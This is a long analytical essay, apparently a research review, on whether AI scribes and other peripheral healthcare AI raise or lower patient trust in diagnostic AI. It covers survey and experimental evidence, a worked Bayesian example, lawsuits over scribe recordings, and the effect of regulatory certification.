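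*Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* (Mertz, Toskovich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 40 studies of trust in healthcare AI found in a March 2024 search. Judging by the review's descriptions, none made this comparison. Surveys of patients who have already had a visit with a scribe cannot replace it. Only 30% of the New York patients in Lawrence and colleagues' study were comfortable with the technology helping with diagnosis. A visit with a scribe therefore does not make most people comfortable with that use, but the figure might have been even lower without the visit.

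### How trust could spread

Familiarity is the simplest explanation. People often become less wary of something they encounter repeatedly without harm, so after ten visits with an AI scribe, a patient may no longer find AI in the consulting room strange.

A patient who reads an accurate AI-written note might also conclude that AI is good at medicine in general, and so expect a diagnostic system to be good too.

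Patients may instead trust a tool because they trust the doctor or hospital that uses it. A patient who has relied on the same doctor for twenty years may accept an AI system because she recommends it, much as he accepts her choice of laboratory.

These mechanisms predict different things:

| Mechanism | What should matter most | When a scribe should make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | How often the patient notices the AI | The patient is unaware of it, or already uses AI every day |
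| Conclusion about medical AI | How well the tool seems to work | The patient sees note-taking and diagnosis as unrelated tasks |
| Trust in the doctor or hospital | Whether someone the patient trusts vouches for the AI | The doctor can vouch for the diagnostic system directly |

Patients can become familiar with AI only if they notice it, and many may not. *Patient perspectives about deployment of artificial intelligence decision support tools* reports on 313 patients of a public health system in San Francisco. While 84% knew of commercial uses of AI, only 47% had heard that it could summarise medical records. Only 5% of the patients invited replied, and most of those were comfortable with technology, so awareness among the rest may well be lower. Hospitals could tell patients more. Kikuchi (2026) reports in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* that 72% of Americans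 think it extremely or very important for a provider to tell them when it uses AI in their care.

Familiarity can also reduce trust. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) cites a review by Glikson and Woolley, who found that trust in virtual assistants and in AI built into other software tends to start high and fall with use, possibly because people expect too much at first. For example, a patient who assumed that an AI scribe never made mistakes could be disappointed when she found an error in her notes.

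### Are people who use AI more trusting?

Mertz and colleagues conclude that people more familiar with AI are more likely to trust it, but only about seven of the 40 studies link experience with AI, or good experiences of it, to greater trust. In two of these, doctors who were apprehensive at first came to trust a system after working with it. By contrast, clinicians' trust in a blood utilisation calculator was not significantly related to their experience of it or their familiarity with AI in general.

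Much of this research concerns clinicians rather than patients. A radiologist who has spent months comparing an AI program's findings with her own has tested the program she is asked to trust, whereas a patient whose doctor uses an AI scribe has learned nothing about how well another program reads scans. The studies also measure different things, and the 15 that define trust all define it differently.

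*Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients’ Trust* (Chen and Cui, 2025) reports the most detailed survey of the public. In June 2024, Chen and Cui asked 1,762 American adults to imagine having moderate symptoms and considering a visit to "Doctor M", who had average experience. They randomly varied what people read about the doctor's use of AI, with ChatGPT as the example. The figures below show how willing people were to seek the doctor's help, on a scale from 0 to 1.

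| Description of Doctor M | Willingness to seek help |
|---|---|
| Does not use AI at all | 0.63 |
| No mention of AI | 0.50 |
| Uses AI moderately | 0.34 |
| Uses AI extensively | 0.30 |

People who often used AI in their own lives lost less trust in doctors who used it. This is probably the best evidence in any of the surveys that familiarity raises trust. But Chen and Cui did not assign people to use AI. Someone who is already impressed by AI is more likely to use it every day and less likely to object when a doctor uses it.

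A hypothetical example shows how large the resulting error can be. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 patients like AI and 700 do not. Of those who like it, 90% agree to a scribe and 80% would trust an AI diagnosis. Among the others, 40% agree to a scribe and 30% would trust an AI diagnosis. If the scribe changes nobody's mind, 54.5% of the patients who had one will still trust an AI diagnosis, compared with 33.3% of those who did not. A survey would find a gap of about 21 points even though using the scribe had no effect on trust.

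Knowledge of AI is even less consistently linked to trust. In Chen and Cui's survey, doctors who used AI lost slightly more trust among people who said they knew a lot about AI, although this could easily be due to chance (P = 0.08). Busch and colleagues found the opposite among hospital patients. Of the 211 who called themselves AI experts, 77% were confident that AI would improve healthcare, compared with 48.5% of all patients.

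Chen and Cui suggest that people may overestimate their own knowledge, or that those who know more are more aware of AI's faults. The surveys also asked different questions, one about a doctor using a general chatbot and the other about whether AI would improve healthcare. A well-informed person could sensibly avoid such a doctor and still expect AI to improve healthcare.

*Influencing public acceptance of artificial intelligence (AI) in healthcare delivery* (Aras, Drakos and colleagues, 2026) reports another survey, conducted in 2024 with 568 American adults. The odds of using AI for health or personal care were 2.75 times as high among people who used telehealth (seeing a doctor by video or telephone) as among those who didn't. Experience with one kind of digital care might lead people to try another. But only about 50 people in the sample used AI for health, and telehealth patients still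 talk to a human doctor.

The link is also with using AI, not with trusting it. In the survey, 15% of respondents said they would trust ChatGPT's diagnosis of a serious illness, compared with 92% for a physician's. People who are comfortable online, or who have trouble getting to a clinic, might choose both telehealth and a chatbot without either affecting their opinion of the other.

General attitudes towards technology may explain much of this. In *Trust and Acceptance Challenges in the Adoption of AI Applications*, Kauttonen, Rousi and Alamäki (2025) asked 1,100 people about eight uses of AI, from activity monitoring to robotic surgery. People's attitudes to technology and their use of it predicted trust better than the particular application did. *Understanding AI Acceptance in Healthcare and 'Glue Ear' Diagnosis* reports a similar pattern in a survey of clinicians and service users about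 AI that helps to diagnose fluid in the middle ear. Approval of AI in healthcare generally correlated with approval of this use at 0.83, where 1 would be a perfect match.

A general attitude of this kind could help the proposal, because if a good scribe improved that attitude, opinions of diagnostic AI should improve too. But an attitude formed over years of using phones, computers and chatbots might barely change after a few visits to the doctor. The surveys show that people hold such attitudes, but they don't show how easily a scribe could change them.

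### Trust that comes from the doctor

Interviews with patients also support the idea that trust comes from the doctor. *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics* (Berger, Håland and Solbjør, 2025) reports interviews with 18 Norwegian men aged 59 to 79 whose doctors had diagnosed low-risk prostate cancer with help from an AI tool that analyses MRI scans. Unlike most survey respondents, these men had experience of clinical AI.

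The patients' trust had little to do with the software, and several did not understand how their doctors had used it. After good experiences with hernia operations, joint replacements and other care, they expected the same professionals to use AI sensibly. One man said "it really comes down to trust in the person". If the experts used the tool, had experience with it and trusted it, he saw no reason to question them.

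The men could accept AI working alone on something like a broken bone, but not on prostate cancer, where they thought a mistake would matter more. They wanted a doctor to explain the result and take responsibility for it. Good experience with AI in a low-risk task might therefore leave them just as unwilling to let it diagnose cancer alone.

Trust in a hospital does not guarantee willingness to use its AI. For *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 Belgian men with localised prostate cancer. About 86% agreed that health institutions provide the best quality of care, but only 45% would want to use an AI tool in prostate cancer diagnosis. Another 45% were unsure and 10% would not want to. The men who hesitated worried most about losing human contact and about who would be accountable. In later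 interviews, patients again wanted a doctor to vouch for the result.

*Determinants of Trust in Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Health-Related Decision-Making*, a survey in Saudi Arabia, found that people who were more satisfied with their care trusted AI more, but people who had a better relationship with their doctor trusted it less. Perhaps patients with a good doctor feel less need for AI. They might still accept an AI system that their doctor recommended, even if they trust AI less for health decisions in general.

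If trust mainly comes from doctors, a hospital may not need to start with peripheral tools to win it. A doctor could explain a diagnostic system to patients who had never encountered an AI scribe. Peripheral tools might still help indirectly, because doctors who like their scribe may speak more warmly of AI. But using a scribe teaches a doctor little about how well a diagnostic system works, so patients would have more reason to trust her recommendation if she had also checked that system's results.

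A scribe could also make patients trust their doctor more by freeing the doctor to pay attention to them. The Hawaiian study gives little sign of this, since patients' ratings of how carefully the clinician listened barely changed.

### Has the public become more comfortable?

American national surveys do not show that people became much more comfortable with clinical AI as scribes and chatbots spread rapidly between 2022 and 2026. If experience with these tools had had a large effect, such surveys might have shown it. In June 2026, the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, surveyed 3,488 adults. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that 60% were uncomfortable with AI involvement in tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, and 30% were comfortable.

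When Pew asked Americans a similar question in December 2022, shortly after the release of ChatGPT, 60% were also uncomfortable and 39% were comfortable. Comfort may not have fallen by the full nine points since then. A tenth of respondents took no side in 2026, compared with almost none in 2022, and a change in the question or the answer options could explain that difference. Still, these figures give no evidence that comfort has risen.

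Young adults had also become more pessimistic since 2022 about what AI would do for patients' health. They are probably among the heaviest users of chatbots, so this is some evidence against the idea that familiarity produces trust.

*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports that nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health information find them helpful. People who found them useless have presumably stopped using them, which raises this figure. Someone can also find a chatbot helpful for understanding a blood test without wanting AI to choose a treatment.

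In the Health Foundation's surveys in Britain, support for administrative AI grew between 2024 and 2025, but support for AI in patient care did not. This is consistent with people warming to AI in paperwork without changing their minds about diagnosis, though a single year may be too short for opinions to carry over from one to the other.

None of these trends is conclusive, because much else happened in the same years. People read about chatbots giving dangerous advice, families suing an insurer over its algorithm, and AI threatening jobs. Without good experiences of scribes, comfort with clinical AI might have fallen. Peripheral AI is not always a good experience, either. In Pew's 2026 survey, Americans were least open to AI deciding on health insurance claims, which is arguably administrative work, and most open to AI translating for patients. Any effect of scribes alone would be hard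 to detect in a national average, especially when many patients do not know whether one has been used in their care.

### Experiments with robots and other automated tools

The nearest causal evidence comes from outside healthcare. In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018) recruited 32 people, mostly in their twenties, at a university in Singapore. Each experiment used either a robot that picked up objects and moved around a mock flat, or a self-driving car in virtual reality.

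Participants first sorted 12 tasks by type and difficulty. They rated how much they trusted the machine to perform three of the tasks, from 1 to 7, watched it either succeed or fail at two tasks, and then rated the same three tasks again. The researchers assigned the demonstrations at random, so differences in the final ratings are much better evidence of cause and effect than a survey can provide.

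Watching the robot do some tasks changed people's trust in it for others, most for tasks of the same type but also somewhat for tasks of a different type. One participant who had seen the robot pick up a bottle trusted it with a can of crisps because the shapes were similar. How far a scribe's success carried over would therefore depend partly on whether patients saw note-taking and diagnosis as similar tasks. They might, since both begin with listening to the patient, but nobody seems to have asked patients whether they do.

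Soh and colleagues also conclude that trust transfers more readily to easier tasks than to harder ones. Among people who had watched the car succeed, trust in an easier task differed from trust in the task they had watched by 1.25 points on average, compared with 2.43 points for a harder task. A car that can park backwards between other cars can presumably manage an empty car park, but success in the empty car park is weaker evidence that it can do the harder manoeuvre. This finding is unfavourable to starting with peripheral uses, because moving from scribes to diagnosis means going from an easier task to a harder one.

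This result is weaker than it looks, because it rests on about 16 people and compares ratings of two tasks after the demonstration, without measuring how much trust in the harder task had risen. People would probably trust a machine less with a harder task even if watching it succeed at an easy one had raised their trust in both.

Other experiments have tested whether people judge several automated tools separately or as one system. In early work by Lee and Moray, people supervising a simulated pasteurisation plant could lose trust in one part without losing trust in the others. Later studies often found the opposite. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice had 36 people monitor two gauges, each with its own automated aid, during a simulated drone flight. They tended to treat the aids as a unit even though one was more reliable.

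Airline passengers may be a better comparison for patients, because both depend on equipment they neither choose nor operate. *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust* describes an experiment in which people who learned of a fault in an aircraft's oxygen masks also trusted its other automated devices less, although those devices worked independently of the masks.

The way tools are presented can affect whether a fault in one changes trust in the others. Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, had 82 students use a simulated phone app to control the lights in four rooms. Every room's system worked perfectly at first, and then one became 60% reliable. When a single voice assistant ran all four rooms, trust changed for every room. When each room had its own named assistant with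 its own voice, trust fell only for the faulty one.

A hospital might therefore lead people to connect its scribe more closely with its diagnostic software by presenting them as one assistant. But these experiments made one part of a system fail or work badly, so they show that people connect separate tools, not that a good tool raises trust in another.

These laboratory settings also differ greatly from a hospital. Soh and colleagues' participants watched only two tasks, neither of them critical, and could see whether the machine had succeeded. A patient may encounter an AI scribe for years but usually cannot tell whether its notes are accurate, so the patient can learn less from its successes.

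People's reported trust may not predict their behavior, either. In Lopez and colleagues' experiment, students with a single assistant reported changes in trust for all four rooms, but they reduced their use of automation only in the room where it had become unreliable. Similarly, a patient might report more trust in medical AI after a year with a good scribe and still ask for a doctor's opinion on a scan.

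## What happens to trust when a peripheral tool fails?

People seem to generalise from an AI system's failure more readily than from a person's. Failures in clerical work may be especially damaging to trust, because most people think such work is easy. Almost all the evidence comes from experiments outside healthcare, and no study appears to have measured how an AI scribe's failure affects patients' trust in other medical AI.

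### From one algorithm to another

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 preregistered studies of this effect, with 3,724 participants in all. The main studies concerned government services, such as unemployment and disability benefits.

In one study, 205 American adults read about Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy in Arkansas. The state had allotted her 56 hours of home care a week, but a recalculation in 2016 cut that to 32. Some participants read that an algorithm had done the recalculation, as in the real case, and others read that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make wrong calculations for Kentucky. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

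The gap was about the same size in a nationally representative sample and among people who had trained or worked in technology, so technical knowledge does not seem to prevent the effect. The half-point difference is modest, though. The Arkansas study also had no group that read about a correct calculation, so some participants may already have expected more mistakes from algorithms.

Longoni and colleagues think the main reason is that people see algorithms as more alike than humans are. In two studies, they varied what participants knew about the second decision-maker. The figures are average ratings of how likely that decision-maker was to make mistakes.

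| Study | Second decision-maker | Algorithm | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences | No further description | 5.28 | 4.39 |
| Differences | Described as having little in common with others doing the job | 4.64 | 4.45 |
| Oversight | Works alone | 5.39 | 4.60 |
| Oversight | Algorithm assists a person who makes the final decision | 4.30 | – |

When participants read that the states' algorithms came from different contractors and had little in common, the gap between algorithms and people almost disappeared, which simple dislike of algorithms would not explain.

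The oversight result looks encouraging for scribes, whose drafts a doctor is supposed to check, but the study did not test how people react when human oversight fails too. The algorithm that failed in the study had worked alone, and only the second one had a human supervisor. When a scribe's false statement gets into a patient's record, the doctor's review has also failed.

*Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) reports a newer, more closely related experiment in which participants judged a technician who succeeded or failed. Among the 219 whose technician had AI support, failure lowered trust in the technician but had no significant effect on trust in the AI, though a small effect could go undetected in a group of this size. If patients react similarly to a bad note, they will mostly blame the doctor who signed it. That could still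 reduce trust in diagnostic AI, because many patients seem to trust it only as much as they trust the doctor using it.

Whether an AI's failure reflects on other AIs more than a person's failure reflects on other people may also depend on how the two are compared. In *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024), participants read about a human or AI assistant that deliberately downloaded malicious software at work. In one experiment, an unnamed chatbot damaged the moral reputation of chatbot assistants about as much as an unnamed human damaged that of human assistants. In another, the assistant had a name and participants judged AIs or humans in general. There, only the AI's behaviour counted against its whole group.

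None of these studies tested whether a failure at an easy task lowers trust in AI for a harder one. Longoni and colleagues' participants mostly judged AI doing the same kind of job in another state or agency, and those uses are more alike than an AI scribe and a system that reads scans.

### Mistakes that a person would not make

An error's effect on trust also depends on how avoidable it looks. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested this with 414 school mathematics problems. An old version of ChatGPT solved 82% of them, compared with 67% for the average person. Its success was unrelated to how hard people found a problem.

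The 911 participants who predicted its performance nevertheless expected it to do worse on problems that people find hard. They lost more confidence when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one, and gained more when it solved a hard problem than an easy one. This is a sensible way to judge a person, since someone who cannot add fractions probably cannot do algebra either, but it works badly for an AI system whose strengths and weaknesses differ from a person's.

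Dreyfuss and Raux then ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot on the website ParentData that answers parents' questions using answers checked by humans. Dewey sometimes misunderstands a question and gives a good answer to a different one. For example, a parent who asks which car seat to buy might get advice on where in the car to install it, or on the best brand of baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person might make the first mistake and would be very unlikely to make the second.

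The researchers recruited 905 people who were parents, expecting a child or trying to have one. Each saw five real exchanges with Dewey, three with useful answers followed by two with useless ones. For half the participants, the useless answers were ones that other parents had rated as fairly reasonable misunderstandings. The rest saw answers rated as unreasonable but no less useful.

| Outcome | Reasonable mistakes | Unreasonable mistakes |
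|---|---|---|
| Chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles | 49% | 39% |
| Used the chatbot within three weeks | 3.3% | 1.3% |

Trust fell in both groups, but the drop was 75% larger after the unreasonable mistakes. The difference in actual use is less certain because it comes from only about 15 people in one group and 6 in the other.

This pattern is unfavourable for a peripheral tool. Most patients probably think that writing down what somebody said is easy, even if summarising a consultation well takes skill, so they may learn little about the tool from an accurate note. A note describing an examination that never took place could look like the baby food answer, because a human note-taker would be unlikely to make that mistake. Confusing two drugs with similar names might seem more forgivable, even though it could be more dangerous.

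By the same reasoning, an AI system that found a tumour several radiologists had missed would gain a great deal of trust. Peripheral tools have few opportunities to impress patients this way.

### An invented example

The following numbers are invented to show how a rational person could lose far more confidence from one clerical failure than they had gained from several successes.

Suppose a patient thinks there is a 50% chance that medical AI is competent. Competent AI handles a clerical task correctly 99% of the time, and incompetent AI 95% of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief based on evidence, compares how likely each kind of AI was to produce what the patient saw.

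The patient first sees ten successes:

- Competent AI produces ten successes with probability 0.99¹⁰ = 0.904.
- Incompetent AI produces them with probability 0.95¹⁰ = 0.599.
- The belief that AI is competent becomes 0.904 ÷ (0.904 + 0.599) = 0.60, or 60%.

The next task goes wrong, which happens 1% of the time with competent AI and 5% of the time with incompetent AI:

- For competent AI, the whole sequence has probability 0.904 × 0.01 = 0.0090.
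- For incompetent AI, it has probability 0.599 × 0.05 = 0.0299.
- The belief becomes 0.0090 ÷ (0.0090 + 0.0299) = 0.23, or 23%.

Ten successes added 10 percentage points, and one failure removed 37. The patient would need about 39 more successes to return to 60%.

This result depends mostly on the error rates. The two kinds of AI succeed almost equally often, but incompetent AI fails five times as often, so a failure is much stronger evidence of which kind the patient has than a success is. If incompetent AI failed only 2% of the time, the belief that the AI is competent would rise to 53% after ten successes and then fall to 36% after one failure. A success would be stronger evidence on a harder task. If competent AI succeeded 80% of the time and incompetent AI 40%, a single success would raise the belief from 50% to 67%, more than ten clerical successes did.

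The patient in the example is also unlucky, because competent AI gets all of the first ten tasks right for about 90% of patients. If every patient used competent AI and followed Bayes' rule, their average belief after ten tasks would be about 56%, including those who saw mistakes. So a good tool can raise trust overall, as long as patients see its successes as well as its failures. That may be too optimistic for scribes, because few patients check an accurate note and more than 1% of drafts contain mistakes.

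The example also assumes that people see AI as competent at everything or at nothing, so that a clerical failure counts fully against diagnosis, and that they follow Bayes' rule. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) provides evidence on both assumptions. In the study, 240 American adults worked with one simulated AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures, in random order. The AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on the picture questions. After each of the ten rounds of a task, participants saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

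Participants carried part of their opinion from one task to the next. If someone's estimate at the end of a task was 10 points higher, their first estimate for the next task was typically 3 to 4 points higher. At that rate, ten clerical successes in the invented example would raise the patient's confidence in AI diagnosis by 3 or 4 points, and the failure would lower it by 11 to 15. These figures are rough, partly because people who think well of AI may rate it highly in any task.

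Participants also changed their estimates only about half as much as Bayes' rule implies. If each piece of evidence in the example had half its normal weight, the belief would rise from 50% to 55% after the ten successes and then fall to 35% after the failure, so the failure would still outweigh the successes.

### Lawsuits over recordings

The best-known lawsuits over AI scribes concern consent rather than accuracy. Patients in several American states have sued health systems for allegedly recording consultations without permission. The allegations remain unproven.

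One case involves Sharp HealthCare in San Diego, which began using the Abridge scribe in April 2025. *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (de Marco, 2025) reports that Jose Saucedo says he discovered the recording of his July appointment only when he read his notes. The lawsuit alleges that Abridge added statements to patients' notes saying they had been told of the recording and had consented, even when this had not happened. By the lawsuit's estimate, Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. Sharp declined to comment. A round-up by the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) lists another Californian case with similar claims.

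In April 2026, three patients sued two more Californian health systems, Sutter Health and MemorialCare. Potter Handy's *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) alleges that the patients were not clearly told that an AI system would record them and send the audio to outside servers. It does not name Abridge, whose scribe the health systems used, as a defendant. eMarketer's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent* notes that Abridge's website gives clinicians a script for asking for consent. If the allegations are true, the fault may lie more in how the health systems used the scribe than in the software.

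More cases followed in November 2026. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) reports a claim that health care providers' use of AI breaks Pennsylvania's wiretapping law. In Ohio, a parent has sued Dayton Children's Hospital, alleging that Abridge used recordings of patients to improve its products without proper consent. The hospital told Van Alstin that it strongly disputes the allegations (*Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*).

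These cases concern a different part of trust from the invented example. A scribe could transcribe every word correctly and still lose a patient's trust if the hospital hid its use. A false statement of consent combines error with concealment, because the record is wrong in a way that protects the hospital. Manoli and colleagues' results suggest that people may hold one AI's immoral behaviour against others. But in their experiments, the AI itself behaved badly, whereas these patients accuse hospitals.

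None of these sources measured patients' trust. The lawsuits show that some patients object strongly, but neither the lawsuits nor the press coverage can show how many others have heard of the cases or changed their minds about medical AI. Sharp could look for an effect by comparing how many patients refused the scribe before and after the lawsuit. It would have to account for any change in how staff ask for consent, because patients who were never asked could not have refused.

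### Whether small failures are useful

Supporters of starting with peripheral uses can reply that medical AI will fail somewhere, and that a bad clinic letter does less harm than a missed cancer. Staff can correct the letter, and patients and doctors may learn when to rely on AI. Each of these claims has some support.

Clerical failures usually do less direct harm than clinical ones, but they may not do proportionately less damage to trust. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* compared several domains with different stakes. It found no evidence that failure affected trust in the human-AI team differently across these domains, though the study may have been too small to detect a difference.

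Such failures can also be expensive for hospitals. The complaint against Sutter and MemorialCare cites a California law that allows damages of $5,000 per unlawful recording. If 100,000 patients were each unlawfully recorded once, damages could reach $500 million, though a court might award nothing.

Small failures also prevent clinical ones only if someone learns from them. If a hospital uses an AI scribe for three years, learns nothing from its failures, and then introduces a diagnostic system with its own faults, patients will experience both sets of failures.

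Correction may help to restore trust. Longoni and colleagues cite a study by Berger and colleagues, which found that after a mistake, people did not turn away from an algorithm that could learn any more than from a human adviser. A hospital that showed patients how it had fixed an error might keep their trust in the same way, but nobody seems to have tested this with scribes. Patients may struggle to prove that a note is wrong. AMA's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* reports that a judge in Washington state likened a scribe's audio to a doctor's handwritten notes and ruled that the audio served administrative purposes. Under that ruling, a patient who disputes a note has no right to hear the recording.

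The best evidence that people can learn when to rely on AI comes from another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux. Participants chose 60 times whether to give a mathematics problem to a human or an AI, and saw after each choice whether it had succeeded. Humans were better at the easy problems and AI at the hard ones. When the AI had a name and a chatty manner, 55% of participants ended up using it only for the hard problems, which was the best policy, and 34% used it for every problem. When the researchers presented it as an impersonal "black box", 73% chose the best policy and 15% used it for every problem.

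Many people can therefore learn where AI is useful, especially if it does not seem human. But these participants saw dozens of results and knew at once whether each answer was right. Doctors get similar feedback when they check an AI scribe's drafts, but most patients get no such feedback.

Hospitals could try to limit the damage from a failure by telling patients that the scribe and the diagnostic system come from different companies and work differently. In Longoni and colleagues' study, a similar explanation almost removed the extra suspicion of other algorithms. But patients who accept the explanation also have less reason to let good experiences with the scribe raise their trust in the diagnostic system. The proposal to start with peripheral uses depends on patients generalising from good experiences, and a hospital cannot easily encourage that while asking them not to generalise from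 bad ones.

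## Does skipping certification give up a source of trust?

Patients who cannot judge an AI system may rely on an authority that has reviewed it. In American experiments, official approval moderately raised trust in diagnostic AI. It is harder to estimate how much trust an AI scribe would lose by skipping certification, because nobody seems to have tested whether approval would raise patients' trust in scribes, and few patients know which tools are approved.

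### Choosing between visits

Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 American adults to imagine that an AI system would diagnose their rash from a photograph. The survey ran from December 2024 to January 2025. Each person saw six pairs of visits, chose one visit from each pair, and rated their trust in each diagnosis. The visits varied at random in the AI's performance, training data and approvals, and in whether a clinician was present. The researchers estimated how much each feature changed the chance that someone would choose a visit, averaged over the other features.

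| Feature | Compared with | Increase in the chance of choosing the visit |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 points |
| AI as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 24.8 points |
| AI as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | 19.1 points |
| Clinician present | No clinician | 18.4 points |
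| AI trained on representative data | No information about the data | 11.9 points |
| FDA approval | No FDA approval | 11.1 points |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic | No such certification | 11.1 points |
| Certification by the local hospital | No such certification | 7.8 points |

The Mayo Clinic, a famous American hospital group, represented national certification by a non-government body. An 11-point difference means people chose visits with FDA approval about 56% of the time and visits without it about 44%. Their trust ratings followed nearly the same pattern.

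Approval might matter more in practice than these figures suggest. Everyone in the survey learned how the AI compared with doctors, which patients rarely do. Without that information, patients might treat approval as a sign that the system works well. But the survey could also exaggerate the effect of approval, because it drew people's attention to approval and contrasted it with an explicit statement that the AI was not approved. A clinic is unlikely to tell patients that the FDA has not approved its scribe.

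Most makers of medical AI also cannot use a word as strong as "approved", because the 510(k) route leads only to clearance. The study's design cannot show whether FDA approval adds any trust once a hospital has itself certified the tool.

### What patients want to know

Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, tested a wider range of information with 340 American patients. The participants imagined that their health care provider had recommended a smartwatch app that uses AI to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to blood clots. They compared 16 pairs of information labels for the app, each time choosing the version they would trust more and the version they would be more likely to use. The figures are percentage-point increases in the chance of choosing a version.

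| Information on the label | Trust | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory approval | 19.3 | 13.3 |
| High rather than low accuracy | 16.6 | 14.9 |
| Results checked by the patient's provider | 15.5 | 17.9 |
| Added value compared with usual care | 14.1 | 15.6 |
| Endorsement by medical experts | 7.3 | 9.0 |
| Proactive rather than reactive safety audits | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Approval had the largest effect on trust but only the fourth largest on acceptance, though the top four effects on acceptance were close enough that their order is uncertain. Here the labels without approval did not mention it, so the result does not depend on telling people that a regulator had withheld approval.

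A provider's oversight raised acceptance by 25.3 points among people who were at most somewhat familiar with AI, but by only 9.6 among those who were very or extremely familiar. Stating the device's added value raised it by 18.1 points in the less familiar group and 11.5 in the more familiar one. Zhu and colleagues report no such difference by familiarity for regulatory approval, but approval raised acceptance by 19.9 points among people with high reading health literacy and by 5.8 among those with low literacy. A hospital trying to reassure patients who know little about AI may therefore do better to explain what the doctor checks than to mention regulatory approval.

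These participants were volunteers from a research registry, and about 78% had at least a bachelor's degree, so approval might have less effect on the general public.

### Whether patients know which tools have approval

Most patients cannot compare certified tools with uncertified ones. A patient who does not know that an AI scribe is in use cannot trust it less for lacking approval. Kikuchi reports that in Pew's June 2026 survey, only 16% of Americans said a provider had used AI in their care, while 37% said none had and 46% were not sure. Of that 16%, only about a fifth felt they understood very or extremely well how the provider had used it.

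European patients can look for a CE mark on a health app, but it tells them little. Frey, Leigh and colleagues (2025), in *Preferences and Willingness to Pay for Health App Assessments*, point out that device law gives users only the letters "CE", with no explanation of what was assessed. The letters are the same whether a notified body examined the app or its maker assessed it alone. Many apps have no CE mark, since 215 of the 271 health apps in a sample examined for the Dutch health ministry fell outside device law. *Can Apple and Google continue as health app gatekeepers* notes that the app stores' public data do not readily show which apps are registered devices.

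Patients may assume that somebody has approved the AI. Wolters Kluwer's *Do patients trust AI in healthcare enough to use it?* reports that 81% of patients expect their health system to have explicitly approved any AI tool their doctor uses for clinical decisions. The company sells clinical software, so it has an interest in the answer, but one of the New York patients in Lawrence and colleagues' study made a similar assumption about a scribe. If many people think this way, an uncertified tool loses little trust at first. It could lose more later if they learn from a newspaper or a lawsuit that they were wrong.

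### Approval for a scribe

No study appears to have compared how much approval matters for a scribe and for a diagnostic tool. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 27 studies that used choice experiments like Zhu's. None of the applications it lists is for documentation or administration, and only three of the studies included any feature related to governance. Other kinds of study could have made the comparison, but the studies of FDA approval described here all concern diagnosis.

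In *Public Expectations for Food and Drug Administration Approval* (2026), Carmona Clavijo, Nong and colleagues report a 2023 survey of 982 Americans about an AI tool that helps doctors identify diabetic retinopathy. Of the respondents, 67% said it was fairly or very true that FDA approval was important to them. People who were comfortable with the tool cared more about approval, contrary to what the researchers had expected. The odds of considering approval important were less than half as high for Republicans as for Democrats, and roughly half as high for Black and Hispanic respondents as for white respondents. Approval may therefore do least to reassure some of the people who are most wary of medical AI, though the survey did not measure whether it changed their minds.

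Two studies of certification labels for AI in general disagree about whether they matter more when more is at stake:

- Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, surveyed 302 people about uses that ranged from music recommendations to medical diagnosis. A label raised trust in both low-stakes and high-stakes uses, but more in the high-stakes ones.
- de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, compared job applications with music recommendations in an experiment with 846 people, nearly all of them in Britain. A label raised trust by 0.8 to 1 point on a seven-point scale in both cases, with no significant difference between them.

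If the first result applies to scribes, a scribe would gain less trust from certification than a diagnostic system, but if the second does, it could gain about as much. Neither study included a clerical task in a hospital, and patients might think a mistake in their notes matters more than a bad song recommendation.

Approval might also fail to address much of what concerns patients. When the focus groups in *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* discussed a scribe, participants wanted notice before the visit and asked who could access their data and when the note would enter their record. Some also worried about errors. An FDA review could address the errors, but it would not ensure that clinic staff asked for consent. Shah and colleagues surveyed Stanford patients, and most wanted a scribe at their next visit, presumably without FDA approval to reassure them.

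FDA reviews devices, and a scribe that only documents consultations is probably not one, so its maker would probably have to give it a medical purpose before obtaining clearance. A hospital that later buys a diagnostic system can usually tell patients that the system has been reviewed, whether or not its scribe was. Starting with a scribe therefore does not give up the trust that certification might bring to diagnosis.

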